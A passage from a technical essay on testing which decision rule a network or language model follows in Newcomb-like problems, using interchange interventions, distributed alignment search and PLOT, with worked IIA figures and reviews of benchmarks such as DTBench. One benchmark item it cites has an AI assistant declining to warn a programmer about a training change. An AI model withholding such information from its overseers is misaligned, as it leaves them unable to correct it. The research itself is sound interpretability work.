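| D | interventional | 24 | 83% |
| the finished decision | conditional | 36 | 75% |
| nothing the network uses | conditional | 36 | 75% |

The scores are high because most pairs are easy. For example, when the base has M = 1, every rule takes both boxes whatever value of D is swapped in. If the experimenter scored only the 36 pairs for which "holds D" and "holds the decision" predict different acts, the network's IIA would be zero.

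This alignment fails the definition of constructive abstraction, and showing this requires no averaging. The part is in its "two boxes" state both when M = 10 and D = 0 and when M = 1 and D = 0.8, so one state would have to stand for two values of D, which violates the definition.

### No computation without abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that causal abstraction settles what a network computes. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under translation, relative to a suitable class of maps.

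The argument starts from the view that explaining behaviour by a computation is a kind of causal explanation. A causal explanation has to imply what would have happened if things had been different. An algorithm does this by specifying how each variable would change if another did. If no admissible translation makes these changes match the changes in the network, the algorithm is not a true account of what inside the network causes its behaviour. One could call this requirement "no computation without abstraction", after the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation".

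The conclusion depends on that starting point, which Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt without defending and some philosophers of computation deny. Someone who thinks a network follows the conditional rule whenever its choices fit the rule would not accept the starting point. But that criterion cannot distinguish between algorithms that produce the same choices.

It is harder to say whether abstraction is also enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the equality task in which one part compares the first pair and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part of the circuit compares the second pair separately. But the second pair matches exactly when the final answer agrees with the first comparison, so the circuit can be invertibly re-described with a variable for whether the second pair matches. Under that re-description, the circuit implements the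 algorithm that checks both pairs. Intervening on one of the algorithm's variables can then require changing two of the circuit's mechanisms at once.

A decision network could raise the same problem. Suppose one layer holds M and the product M × D, and later layers only check whether the product exceeds 1. Dividing the product by M gives D, and this re-description is invertible because M is never zero. To swap D, the experimenter divides the product by M, replaces D, and multiplies by the base's M again. The network then acts as the algorithm predicts every time, although it had already done the multiplication before this layer. No linear map can perform the division, so the match disappears if C contains only linear maps. C can also be too narrow. In the trained equality network, researchers found no match when each variable had to occupy its own neurons, but they found one after rotating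 a layer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the permissive definition of implementation but to deny that every implementation explains much. They think a good explanation should predict what the system will do on untested inputs. If a network has learned to multiply a probability difference by a prize, the part of its state that represents the difference should hold 0.8 whether the problem is worded as "the predictor errs once in ten" or "the predictor is right nine times in ten". An elaborate map fitted to the first twelve problems gives no reason to expect this.

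### Calling a state a credence

A match assigns numbers to the network's states. Calling one of these states a "credence that the box is full" adds a claim about what the state represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard take three conditions for representing a property from earlier work by Harding: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

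Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet, but as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, a state can depend strongly on something statistically without representing it. In the running example, a state that varies with the probability of a full box given one-boxing also varies with the number q printed in the problem. An experimenter can separate the two by using problems in which the chooser has to work out the probability, such as the version of Newcomb's problem to which Everitt and colleagues apply Bayes' rule.

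To meet the condition of use, a state must do more than affect the act. If a state makes the network more likely to one-box by the same amount whatever the size of the prize, M, the network uses the state but not as a probability. A credence should matter more when more depends on it, so its effect on the choice has to grow with M. Swapping D into bases with different prizes tests for this, so in this respect a good match already shows much of what is required to call the state a credence.

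Misrepresentation is harder to identify. A credence of 0.9 that the box is full isn't mistaken just because the box is empty; it is mistaken only relative to the information in the problem. Suppose that when a problem gives the predictor's error rate as one in ten, the network enters the state it normally has for q = 0.5, and so takes both boxes with M = 10. The natural explanation is that the network has the wrong credence. But the state also tracks, without error, an odd quantity that equals 0.5 whenever the problem gives an error rate and q otherwise. An algorithm that contains this quantity fits the network better than one that contains q.

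Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation seems to make sense only if we may prefer an algorithm that fits less accurately than others, perhaps because it is simpler and predicts better. Experimenters make the same choice whenever they accept an IIA below 100%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a particular domain, so error alone does not explain failure. For decision rules, the dispute matters mainly when a network chooses badly. With the condition, we can say that the network applies the conditional rule to a mistaken credence, whereas without some standard of error we can say only that it runs a slightly different algorithm.

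### Whether everything implements everything

Philosophers worried about loose mappings before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument by dividing a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, so no state belongs to two stages. If A means "in a state from stage 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B means "in a state from stage 2, 4 or 6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as would a machine that alternates between A and B. John Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

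Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock did. An automaton also specifies what would happen under other conditions, including what would follow from states it never enters on a given run. The rock might not have gone from A to B if its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03. Swaps apply the same requirement to a network, since they test what it would do with values that the base input did not produce.

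But counterfactuals alone do not remove the problem. Chalmers shows that a system with a record of all its inputs and a dial that stays where it is set implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. If such a machine always outputs zero, it implements an automaton that tests numbers for primality and outputs zero regardless of the result. The same problem can arise with a decision network. Suppose the network labels the twelve problems from 1 to 12 and looks up the act for each. An experimenter who may define variables freely can read "D" and "M" off the label. Swapping "D" then means changing the label to that of the problem with the source's q and the base's M. The lookup table gives the right act every time, so IIA for the conditional rule is 100%, even though the network never multiplies a probability difference by a prize.

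To close the loophole, Chalmers requires the automaton's state to have several components, each in its own region of the physical system and each able to vary independently. False implementations remain logically possible, but only if every component records the previous values of all the others. With three components, these records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after a hundred steps, so no realistic system could keep them.

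*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) answers with a weaker claim, that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a finite time. This claim matters in the debate about consciousness because, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains, consciousness seems to depend only on what a system actually does, while computation depends on what it would do in other circumstances. The claim matters much less for decision rules, because taking one box once is compatible with every rule, and a rule consists largely of what the chooser would do if the prize or the probabilities were different.

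Chalmers thought the requirement that variables occupy separate regions might be too strict, since computers with virtual memory do not keep each variable in a fixed place, but he left open how far it could be relaxed. In a neural network, an alignment map relaxes it considerably, because the coordinates for D and M may draw on the same neurons. If the map can be any invertible function, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for it. How strongly a match supports the claim that a network implements a given algorithm therefore depends on which maps the experimenter allows.

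## Choosing decision problems on which the rules differ

The choice of test problems matters as much as the choice of maps. If the three rules agree on every problem in the test, the experiment can't show which rule the network follows, even if the experimenter allows only simple maps, finds the right part of the network and scores every possible swap.

### When two quantities always coincide

The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. An intermediate variable copies X₁ and the output copies the intermediate variable, so X₂ has no effect on the output. The model receives only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

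Suppose someone describes this model by a simple chain, in which an input determines an intermediate variable that determines the output, and aligns the chain's input with X₂, which has no effect. This wrong alignment still passes. On the input (0, 0), for example, setting the intermediate variable to 1 changes the output to 1 in both the model and the chain. The mistake appears only on an input that the post has excluded, such as (1, 0), where the chain predicts 0 and the model returns 1.

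One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. For any abstraction that holds on n inputs, one can construct another low-level model that behaves identically on those inputs but breaks the abstraction on input n + 1. The post's author agreed that nobody should expect a guarantee about new inputs, but objected that the abstraction gets the mechanism wrong even on the two inputs it covers. According to another comment, explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs are acceptable as long as they state the condition, which here is x₁ = x₂. The author answered that stating the condition makes the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one.

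The post intervenes only on the intermediate variable. Copying X₂ alone from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0) would expose the error, because the chain would then predict 1 while the output stayed at 0. That swap creates a combination that neither permitted input produces, so it effectively adds the missing input.

No swap can distinguish decision rules that coincide on a problem. If the act is linked to the outcome only by causing it, the probability of the outcome given the act equals its probability when the act is set from outside. The conditional and interventional hypotheses then assign the same D to every source and predict the same choice after every swap. This is true of many ordinary decisions, including most gambles with stated odds. A network could match an expected-utility algorithm perfectly on thousands of gambles and still fit evidential and causal decision theory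 equally well.

### Counting the swaps

The running example shows how much the choice of problems affects the score. Each swap takes M from the base and D from the source. With only the four causal-link problems, there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and all three hypotheses score 100% whichever of the three rules the network follows.

All twelve problems give 144 pairs. The earlier IIA figures were for a network that follows the conditional rule, and the next table extends them to three other networks. The number of mismatches is in brackets. In the first three rows, the swapped part holds D.

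| Network | Conditional hypothesis | Interventional hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the conditional rule | 100% (0) | 83.3% (24) | 91.7% (12) |
| Follows the interventional rule | 83.3% (24) | 100% (0) | 91.7% (12) |
| Follows the logical rule | 91.7% (12) | 91.7% (12) | 100% (0) |
| Always takes both boxes | 75% (36) | 91.7% (12) | 83.3% (24) |

For example, the network that follows the conditional rule one-boxes when the base has M = 10 and the source has q = 0.9. Six problems meet each condition, so it one-boxes after 6 × 6 = 36 swaps. Under the interventional hypothesis, D is above zero only if the source also has a causal link. Two of the six sources do, so the hypothesis predicts one-boxing after 12 swaps and is wrong about the other 24. The logical hypothesis also counts the two sources with a same-function link, so it predicts one-boxing after 24 swaps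 and is wrong about the other 12.

The bottom row is the most worrying. A network that takes both boxes whatever the probabilities and prizes scores 91.7% on the interventional hypothesis, higher than a network that correctly calculates conditional expected utility. The interventional rule recommends two boxes after 132 of the 144 swaps, so a network can match it most of the time without calculating anything.

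### Scoring the swaps that separate the rules

Only two of the twelve problems are separating problems, on which the rules recommend different acts, but swaps can also use problems on which the rules recommend the same act. For example, when the source has M = 1, q = 0.9 and a same-function link, every rule recommends taking both boxes, but the rules still give D different values. Copying D into a base with M = 10 then leads to different predicted acts. A pair of a base and a source is *separating* for two hypotheses if the hypotheses predict different acts after the swap. There are 24 such pairs for the conditional and interventional hypotheses, and 12 for the logical hypothesis against each of the others.

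If a network follows one of two rules and the swapped part holds D, then on the pairs where the rules predict different outputs after the swap, the right hypothesis scores 100% and the wrong one 0%. Over all 144 pairs, the same wrong hypothesis scored 83.3% or 91.7%. An experimenter should therefore report IIA on the pairs where the predictions differ, and use the overall figure to check that the network can do the task.

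This does not yet rule out the network that always takes both boxes. In all 24 pairs that separate the conditional hypothesis from the interventional one, the interventional hypothesis predicts taking both boxes, so the constant network scores 100% on that hypothesis. The predicted acts need to be balanced, which requires problems where the two rules disagree in the opposite direction.

One way to build mirrored problems is to replace the prize in the small box with a bill for 1 unit, and to have the large box usually full when the chooser takes both. The match probability q is then 0.1, and D under the conditional rule is −0.8. With M = 10 and a non-causal link, one-boxing is worth 1 under the conditional rule and two-boxing is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the rule takes both boxes. Under the interventional rule the act doesn't change the contents, so the chooser should take one box to avoid the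 bill. Adding a mirrored version of each of the twelve problems gives 576 pairs, and the two hypotheses predict different choices in 48 of them. The interventional hypothesis predicts two boxes in 24 of these and one box in the other 24, so a network that always makes the same choice now scores 50% on them.

A slightly more complex shortcut, taking the small box whenever its contents are worth having and ignoring the large one, still agrees with the interventional hypothesis on all 48 pairs. It passes because D is 0 under the interventional rule for every source in these pairs, so they test only whether the network ignores a dependence it should ignore. The experimenter also has to show that the network uses a dependence when the act is a cause. In the original twelve problems, 12 pairs have a base with M = 10 and a causal source with q = 0.9. The interventional rule requires one-boxing on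 these pairs, so the shortcut fails all of them.

The causal sources also help to catch a wrong alignment. Suppose a network follows the interventional rule, but the experimenter swaps a part of its state that has nothing to do with D. The swap leaves the base's act unchanged, which agrees with the hypothesis in 20 of the original 24 separating pairs but in only 2 of 12 with the causal sources.

#### Separating the conditional and logical rules

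In the running example, the conditional and logical rules differ only because of the common-cause link, and the tickle defence may remove that difference. MacDermott and colleagues mention another problem, XOR Blackmail, on which ordinary evidential theory and the updateful version of functional theory seem to disagree. In the usual version, a homeowner receives a letter demanding $1,000 from an honest and accurate predictor, who sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter. Given the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so the conditional rule recommends paying. But neither the payment nor the homeowner's decision function affects whether there are termites, so the other two rules recommend refusing.

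Problems in which the agent learns something about a prediction before choosing need careful wording. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one if it forecasts one-boxing. An agent that takes one box only when the large box is empty makes every forecast wrong, so the problem's assumption that the predictor is accurate cannot hold for that agent. The version that MacDermott and colleagues use avoids this because the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to a full box. Without such a fix, an experimenter might test a network on a problem that the network's own dispositions make impossible.

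### Prizes fine enough to measure D

The prizes of 1 and 10 in the running example are enough to distinguish a D of 0 from a D of 0.8, but not to measure D with any precision. The act flips at D = 1/M, so if a network one-boxes at M = 10 and two-boxes at M = 1, we can infer only that its D lies between 0.1 and 1.

Several different calculations fit in that range. For a source with a same-function link and q = 0.9, the conditional rule gives D = 2q − 1 = 0.8. A network that mistakenly used q would have D = 0.9, and one that averaged the conditional and interventional rules would have D = 0.4. The choice flips from both boxes to one at M = 1.25 for the first network, about 1.11 for the second and 2.5 for the third. If the experimenter swaps the same D into bases with M = 1.2 and M = 1.3, only the network with D = 0.8, of these three, takes both boxes at the first prize and one box at the second.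 That result places D between 0.77 and 0.83. The experimenter can then check that D varies with q as the rule requires by repeating the test with q = 0.75, where the choice should flip at M = 2, and with q = 0.6, where it should flip at M = 5.

Language models' choices do not always change when the prize changes. The survey *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* asked models whether they would still one-box if the $1,000,000 were only $1,001. In units of the small prize, M is then 1.001, and one-boxing is better under the conditional rule only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes. The question did not state the predictor's accuracy, so a model that assumed an infallible predictor could consistently stay with one box. That assumption does not explain Grok 4's choice, because it calculated about $990 for one-boxing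 and $1,010 for two-boxing and still took one box. No version of expected utility recommends that on those numbers. These were informal conversations, mostly with a single answer per model, but they show that simply changing the prize can reveal when a model is giving a fixed answer.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that varied both the strength of the dependence and the payoffs. Nine language models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and each was told that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, for X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Six of the models defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and cooperated every time at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

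Mutual defection gave each player 1, mutual cooperation gave each 2, and a lone cooperator got nothing. If X% similarity means that the other agent would join in cooperating with probability X% and otherwise defect, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2 × X%, against 1 for staying with defection. A model should therefore switch to cooperating at 50% similarity, or at 20% or 10% when mutual cooperation gives 5 or 10. Kundu and colleagues retested five models with these higher payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B came close to full cooperation once similarity reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, as expected if the models maximise expected utility. The switch points are rough because each decision was sampled only ten times, but a model that cooperated whenever the similarity looked high would not have changed its threshold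 with the payoffs.

### Wording that defeats a memorised answer

Changing the prize tests whether the network calculates, but the network can also recall an answer to a familiar story before it calculates anything. Kundu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they replaced the payoffs with a ranking of the outcomes. The models filled in numbers in their reasoning, usually the textbook payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a problem leaves a quantity unstated, the test may therefore depend on a value the network learned in training.

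New stories for a decision problem are easy to write. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* rewrites the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma as a one-day fair at which two vendors, both instances of the same model, must each hold their price or slash it. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changes both the payoffs and the names of the actions in repeated games, so familiar symmetries no longer hold and a remembered strategy may no longer be good.

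Small cues in a problem can greatly change a model's answers. The post about Kimi describes training Kimi K2.6 on such vendor problems with rewards for defection. After training, the model said in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, up from none before. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered yes in no samples, either before or after training. Its reasoning suggests that the forum's name led it back to the forum's usual view. An experimenter who mentioned LessWrong in the problem would have missed the change.

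Coinciding inputs are a problem here too, because the vocabulary in the running example always varies with the link. Every causal problem mentions a machine, every same-function problem a predictor, and every common-cause problem a hidden trait. A network that one-boxes whenever it reads "predictor" could therefore look as though it follows the logical rule. To separate the vocabulary from the link, some causal problems should include a predictor whose forecast does not affect the box, and some same-function problems should describe "a second run of the same program" without using the word "predictor". The order and names of the two options should also vary, because the network may be choosing whichever option comes first.

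Varied wording also makes the swaps a stricter test. If D comes from a story about vendors and M from a story about boxes, a part of the state that stores a memorized answer to one story is unlikely to produce the right act in the other.

### Checking that the network has understood the problem

A network's choice may differ from the one a rule recommends because the network follows another rule or because it represents the problem incorrectly. Suppose it takes both boxes when M = 10, q = 0.9 and the link is same-function. It might follow the interventional rule, or it might follow the conditional rule but treat the predictor as no better than chance. In both cases its D is 0, and swaps of D will give identical results. The experimenter therefore has to find out what the network has encoded about the problem before testing how it uses that information.

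With a language model, one can ask. Three questions about the running example cover what the three rules need:

- The chooser was seen taking only the large box. How likely is it to be full? (The answer is q for every link.)
- A fault that nobody could foresee made the chooser take only the large box. Did this change how likely the box is to be full? (Yes for the causal link, no for the others.)
- If the chooser's decision function had returned the other act, would whatever fills the box have received a different signal? (Yes for the causal and same-function links, no for the common cause.)

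These questions belong in separate runs, because asking them in the same prompt as the choice could lead the network to reason in a way it otherwise wouldn't. Correct answers show that the network can extract the dependence from the text, but not that it does so when it chooses, which the swaps test.

A network that only makes choices can't answer questions about the problem, but it can be offered a bet. In this bet, the network acts as a bystander who has watched someone else take only the large box and can pay 0.7 for a ticket worth 1 if the box is full. Buying the ticket neither affects the contents nor gives evidence about them, so all three rules recommend buying at q = 0.9 and declining at q = 0.5. A network that chooses differently has not learned the problem correctly, whichever rule it follows.

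Kundu and colleagues encountered such misreadings when their first prompt told models only that they were "X% similar" to the opponent. Some models took this to mean a general likeness in style or values, some an X% chance that the two answers were correlated, and some an X% chance that both came from the same distribution. Each reading implies a different calculation, so the researchers reworded the prompt until most models understood it to describe how the agents reach decisions.

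The similarity percentage was still ambiguous. Most models assumed that an agent that did not choose as they did would defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. Under the second assumption, defecting is worth 1 if the other agent matches and 3 if it doesn't, so cooperating is better only above 75% similarity, compared with 50% under the first. The observed switches between 60% and 80% could therefore reflect how the models interpreted the percentage as much as which decision rule they used.

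A problem that mentions an irrelevant dependence makes a good control. Kundu and colleagues told models that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which doesn't help predict how another agent will choose. Of the five models tested, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the score rose. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%. A researcher running a swap experiment could easily mistake such a response to the number for the conditional rule. In the running example, the equivalent control is a predictor that is right 90% of the time about some other chooser. D should then be 0 under every rule, and a network that one-boxes is responding to the 90% figure regardless of what it measures.

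### Existing question sets and how models do on them

DTBench is the most developed source of ready-made problems. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, wrote most of its questions for the benchmark, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. According to Epoch AI, a second expert checked every answer, and random guessing scores 40% on the questions that have correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of those questions right. The strongest models can therefore work out what each theory recommends in problems about accurate predictors and near-copies, so the questions are now better for checking comprehension than for ranking these models.

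A model may not be able to work out what each decision theory recommends. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a Latvian thesis on how language models behave in Newcomb-like problems, generated variations of the problems by algorithm and collected 5,760 responses. On average, the models favoured evidential decision theory 84% of the time, but they scored 93.8% on questions about evidential theory and only 48.7% on questions about causal theory. If a model often cannot tell what causal theory recommends, its evidential choices do not show that it rejects causal theory, because they may be the only choices it can calculate.

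DTBench's other 130 questions, which are about attitudes, come closer to being problems on which the theories differ. The scoring marks each answer as agreeing with evidential theory only, causal theory only, both or neither, so an experimenter can pick out the questions that separate the two theories. According to *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, the 2024 paper by Oesterheld and co-authors that introduced these questions found that models that were better at decision theory, and more capable in general, were also more inclined to one-box.

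The attitude questions are much less useful for separating the conditional rule from the logical one. Emery Cooper, who checked the benchmark's answers, reviewed the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with evidential theory. Excluding a group that Cooper calls confounded, there were 17 such questions. Cooper thinks that evidential, updateless evidential and functional theory all give the same answer on 13 of them, and that ordinary evidential theory differs from the other two theories on only two questions.

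Another 16 of the model's departures from evidential theory were on the confounded questions, which partly measure something other than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent's behaviour more causal than evidential, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as the causal answer, but it could also come from a view about what assistants owe their users. A swap test should leave such questions out, since no value of D determines the answer.

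Models' statements about decision theory can also change with training. In the experiment on Kimi K2.6, each answer's reward was the average points it would earn against the model's other answers to the same prompt, minus the average for the group. This reward was never negative for defecting or positive for cooperating, so training favoured defection. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the model became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential-only to causal-only and two moved the other way. When Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were asked the same direct question 100 times each, they named functional decision theory every time.

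This unanimity makes the logical rule an obvious hypothesis to test on those two models, but a stated preference for a theory doesn't provide a value of D. Using DTBench's stories in a swap experiment would require adding numerical prizes and probabilities, and writing versions of each story that differ only in the link between act and outcome.

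## Locating beliefs and values inside the network

Once the test problems are ready, the experimenter has to find where the network holds D and M. When a language model with 32 layers processes a problem of 100 tokens, there are 3,200 places to look, one for each token in each layer, and a variable may take up only part of the state at any of them.

### Searching one place at a time

The basic search has four steps:

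1. Pick a layer and a token position.
2. Propose a high-level variable that the state there might hold, such as D.
3. Swap all or part of that state from a source input into a base input.
4. Compare the resulting act with the one the high-level model predicts, and repeat for many pairs.

The order of information in the problem limits where a network can compute D. In most language models, a token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the problem gives the prize, then q, then the link, a network that follows the interventional or logical rule can't compute D before the description of the link.

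The right position to swap also depends on the layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports swapping states in sentences that a model must complete with a noun from earlier in the text. The swap works at the noun in early layers and at the last token in late layers. Likewise, swapping the state at the number "0.9" in an early layer might change the network's act, but the same swap in a late layer might do nothing because the network has already copied the information elsewhere.

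With so many places to try, some will score well by luck, so the experimenter should choose the place using different problems from those in the final test. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models could ask for help at a stated cost. The researchers used 128 calibration questions to scan eight layers at three positions: the cost, the end of the terms and the last token of the prompt. They then fixed one layer for the cost and one for the last token before testing on 512 other questions.

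Whole-state patching is a natural first step because it requires no training and shows where information relevant to the choice passes through. But it swaps everything in the state, and in the last layers the final token's state already contains the decision. Patching there reproduces the source's act whichever rule the network follows. To swap D alone, the experimenter has to divide the state into parts.

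### Directions instead of neurons

Single neurons rarely work, though they are the obvious parts to try first. In the trained equality network, where learned directions did well, the best groups of neurons that Geiger and colleagues found matched the algorithm on only 60% of swaps.

The linear representation hypothesis offers an explanation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalises it by writing a network's state as a sum:

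state = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

Each a is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each z measures how strongly some feature is present in the input. Only a few of the z's are nonzero for any one input, which allows a layer to hold many more features than it has neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Most neurons must then contribute to many features, so copying one neuron's activation slightly changes all of those features.

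*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features as directions. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in a counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend stating the hypothesis for a specific model, location, feature and set of inputs. In the running example, the hypothesis would be that a given layer represents D in a small number of directions on these problems.

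A swap can work even if the representation is curved. If the values of D lie on a circle, copying both dimensions of the plane that contains the circle copies D. The swap fails if D and M use the same directions, for instance if one determines the angle of a pattern and the other determines its length.

As with probes, finding a direction that tracks a variable doesn't show that the network uses that direction. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a direction in a language model's state tracked whether a gambler's gains or losses were final or only on paper. A stronger signal along that direction was associated with a wager 84 Swiss francs larger, but after controlling for differences between the prompts, the association fell to 5 francs and was not statistically significant.

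### Distributed alignment search

DAS finds the directions by training. It rotates the state with an orthogonal matrix R, which changes the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. It then swaps k of the new coordinates and rotates back. Let h_b and h_s be the states at the chosen place on the base and source inputs, and let W be a matrix whose k columns are the directions to swap. The new state is

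h′ = h_b + W Wᵀ(h_s − h_b).

This replaces the base's values along those k directions with the source's and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and holds D along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), it holds 1 if the prize is large and 0 if it is small. A base with D = 0 and a large prize has the state (0.8, −0.6). A source with D = 0.8 and a small prize has the state (0.48, 0.64). Replacing the base's component along the first direction with the source's gives (1.28, 0.04), the state for D = 0.8 and a large prize. Copying only the second neuron would give (0.8, 0.64), which corresponds to a D of about 0.99 instead of 0.8 and a prize signal of about 0.26 instead of 1.

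In a real network the directions are unknown, and DAS learns them as follows:

1. Choose a place, a high-level variable and a value of k.
2. Start from a random orthogonal matrix.
3. For each training pair, use the high-level model to work out the act a* that should follow the swap.
4. Run the network on the base with h′ in place of h_b, and record the probability P(a*) that it gives to that act.
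5. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −log P(a*) over the training pairs. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed.
6. Stop training and calculate IIA on pairs that played no part in it.

DAS does not set the place or k, so the experimenter usually repeats the procedure for many combinations of the two. This calls for three sets of pairs, as in *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026): one to fit the directions, one to choose among the candidates and one for the final score. For decision problems, the final set should also include stories and numbers that do not appear in the other two, because otherwise the learned directions may work only for the wording they were trained on.

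The predicted acts in step 3 come from the decision rule being tested, so training pushes the directions towards that rule. To compare rules fairly, the experimenter should search separately for each one, with the same places, values of k and amount of training, and then compare their scores on the final set.

#### Checking what the directions hold

A successful search may find the inputs used to compute a variable instead of the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found directions that seemed to hold whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". When they swapped the values along these directions, the model's output matched the algorithm's every time. They then trained a second rotation inside those directions to swap the identity of a single word. This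 worked in 97% to 98% of cases, so the directions held the identities of both words, which later layers had yet to compare. In the equality network, the same check succeeded at a rate near chance, which suggests that the network had stored the result of the comparison.

Directions that seem to hold D might also hold q and the link side by side. Swapping them would then be much like changing q and the link in the base problem, and would add little to what the network's ordinary choices already show.

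Two versions of a causal problem with two probabilities make the check possible. The large box is full with probability 0.8 after one-boxing and 0.2 after two-boxing in the first version, and with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 in the second. D is 0.6 in both, so with M = 1.5 every rule takes both boxes. If the directions hold only D, swapping any part of them between the two versions should change nothing. If they hold the two probabilities separately, a second rotation could copy the 0.9 and leave the 0.2 in place. D would then be 0.7 and M × D would be 1.05, so the network would take one box.

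### Boundless DAS and PLOT

Boundless DAS, introduced by Wu, Geiger and colleagues in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), removes the need to choose k by hand. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source's value to mix in. Training adjusts the rotation and the cut-offs between swapped and unswapped coordinates together, while gradually pushing the weights towards 0 or 1. For the final test, each weight is set to exactly 0 or 1.

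They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of saying whether a price lay between two bounds. An algorithm that checks each bound separately reached an IIA of 86%, about the same as the model's 85% accuracy on the task. An algorithm that measures the distance from the midpoint reached only 70%, compared with about 60% for random rotations on the same hypothesis. The successful variables took up only 5% to 10% of the state. Directions learned with one pair of bounds also worked for another, with an IIA of 95%.

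Boundless DAS still takes a lot of computation. Alpaca's states have 4,096 coordinates, so each rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, and the method needs a new matrix for each layer and token position. Wu and colleagues also warn that a failed search does not prove that the network lacks a variable, because the method can miss variables that the network represents in a strongly non-linear way.

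PLOT reduces the computation needed to decide where in the network to look. For each high-level variable, Chang and colleagues record how swapping it changes the algorithm's output on a set of pairs, and they do the same for each candidate part of the network. They then pair variables with parts that have similar effects, using optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the least total mismatch. This requires no gradient descent. The search can start with whole layers and then narrow to parts of the best ones. The result can be used as a swap by itself or to choose where to train DAS.

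| Task | Full DAS | PLOT alone | DAS guided by PLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, small network | 99.7%, 184 seconds | 99.3%, 4 seconds | not reported |
| Binary addition, small recurrent network | 99.1%, 55 seconds | 93.6%, 20 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | 89.6%, 510 minutes | 86.1%, 68 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes |

The percentages are average IIA on test pairs, and for the last two tasks the column for PLOT alone shows the results of its best two-stage version. On the language model, guiding DAS with PLOT lowered accuracy by about two percentage points but made the search 20 times faster. That speedup would help greatly in a decision experiment that has to search separately for several rules and variables.

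PLOT can only separate variables whose swaps have different effects on the chosen pairs. If M were 10 in every problem, swapping D and swapping the finished decision would have the same effect, so PLOT could not show which of the two a part of the network held. The pairs used for matching therefore need varied prizes, just as the test pairs do.

### Credences and utilities as continuous variables

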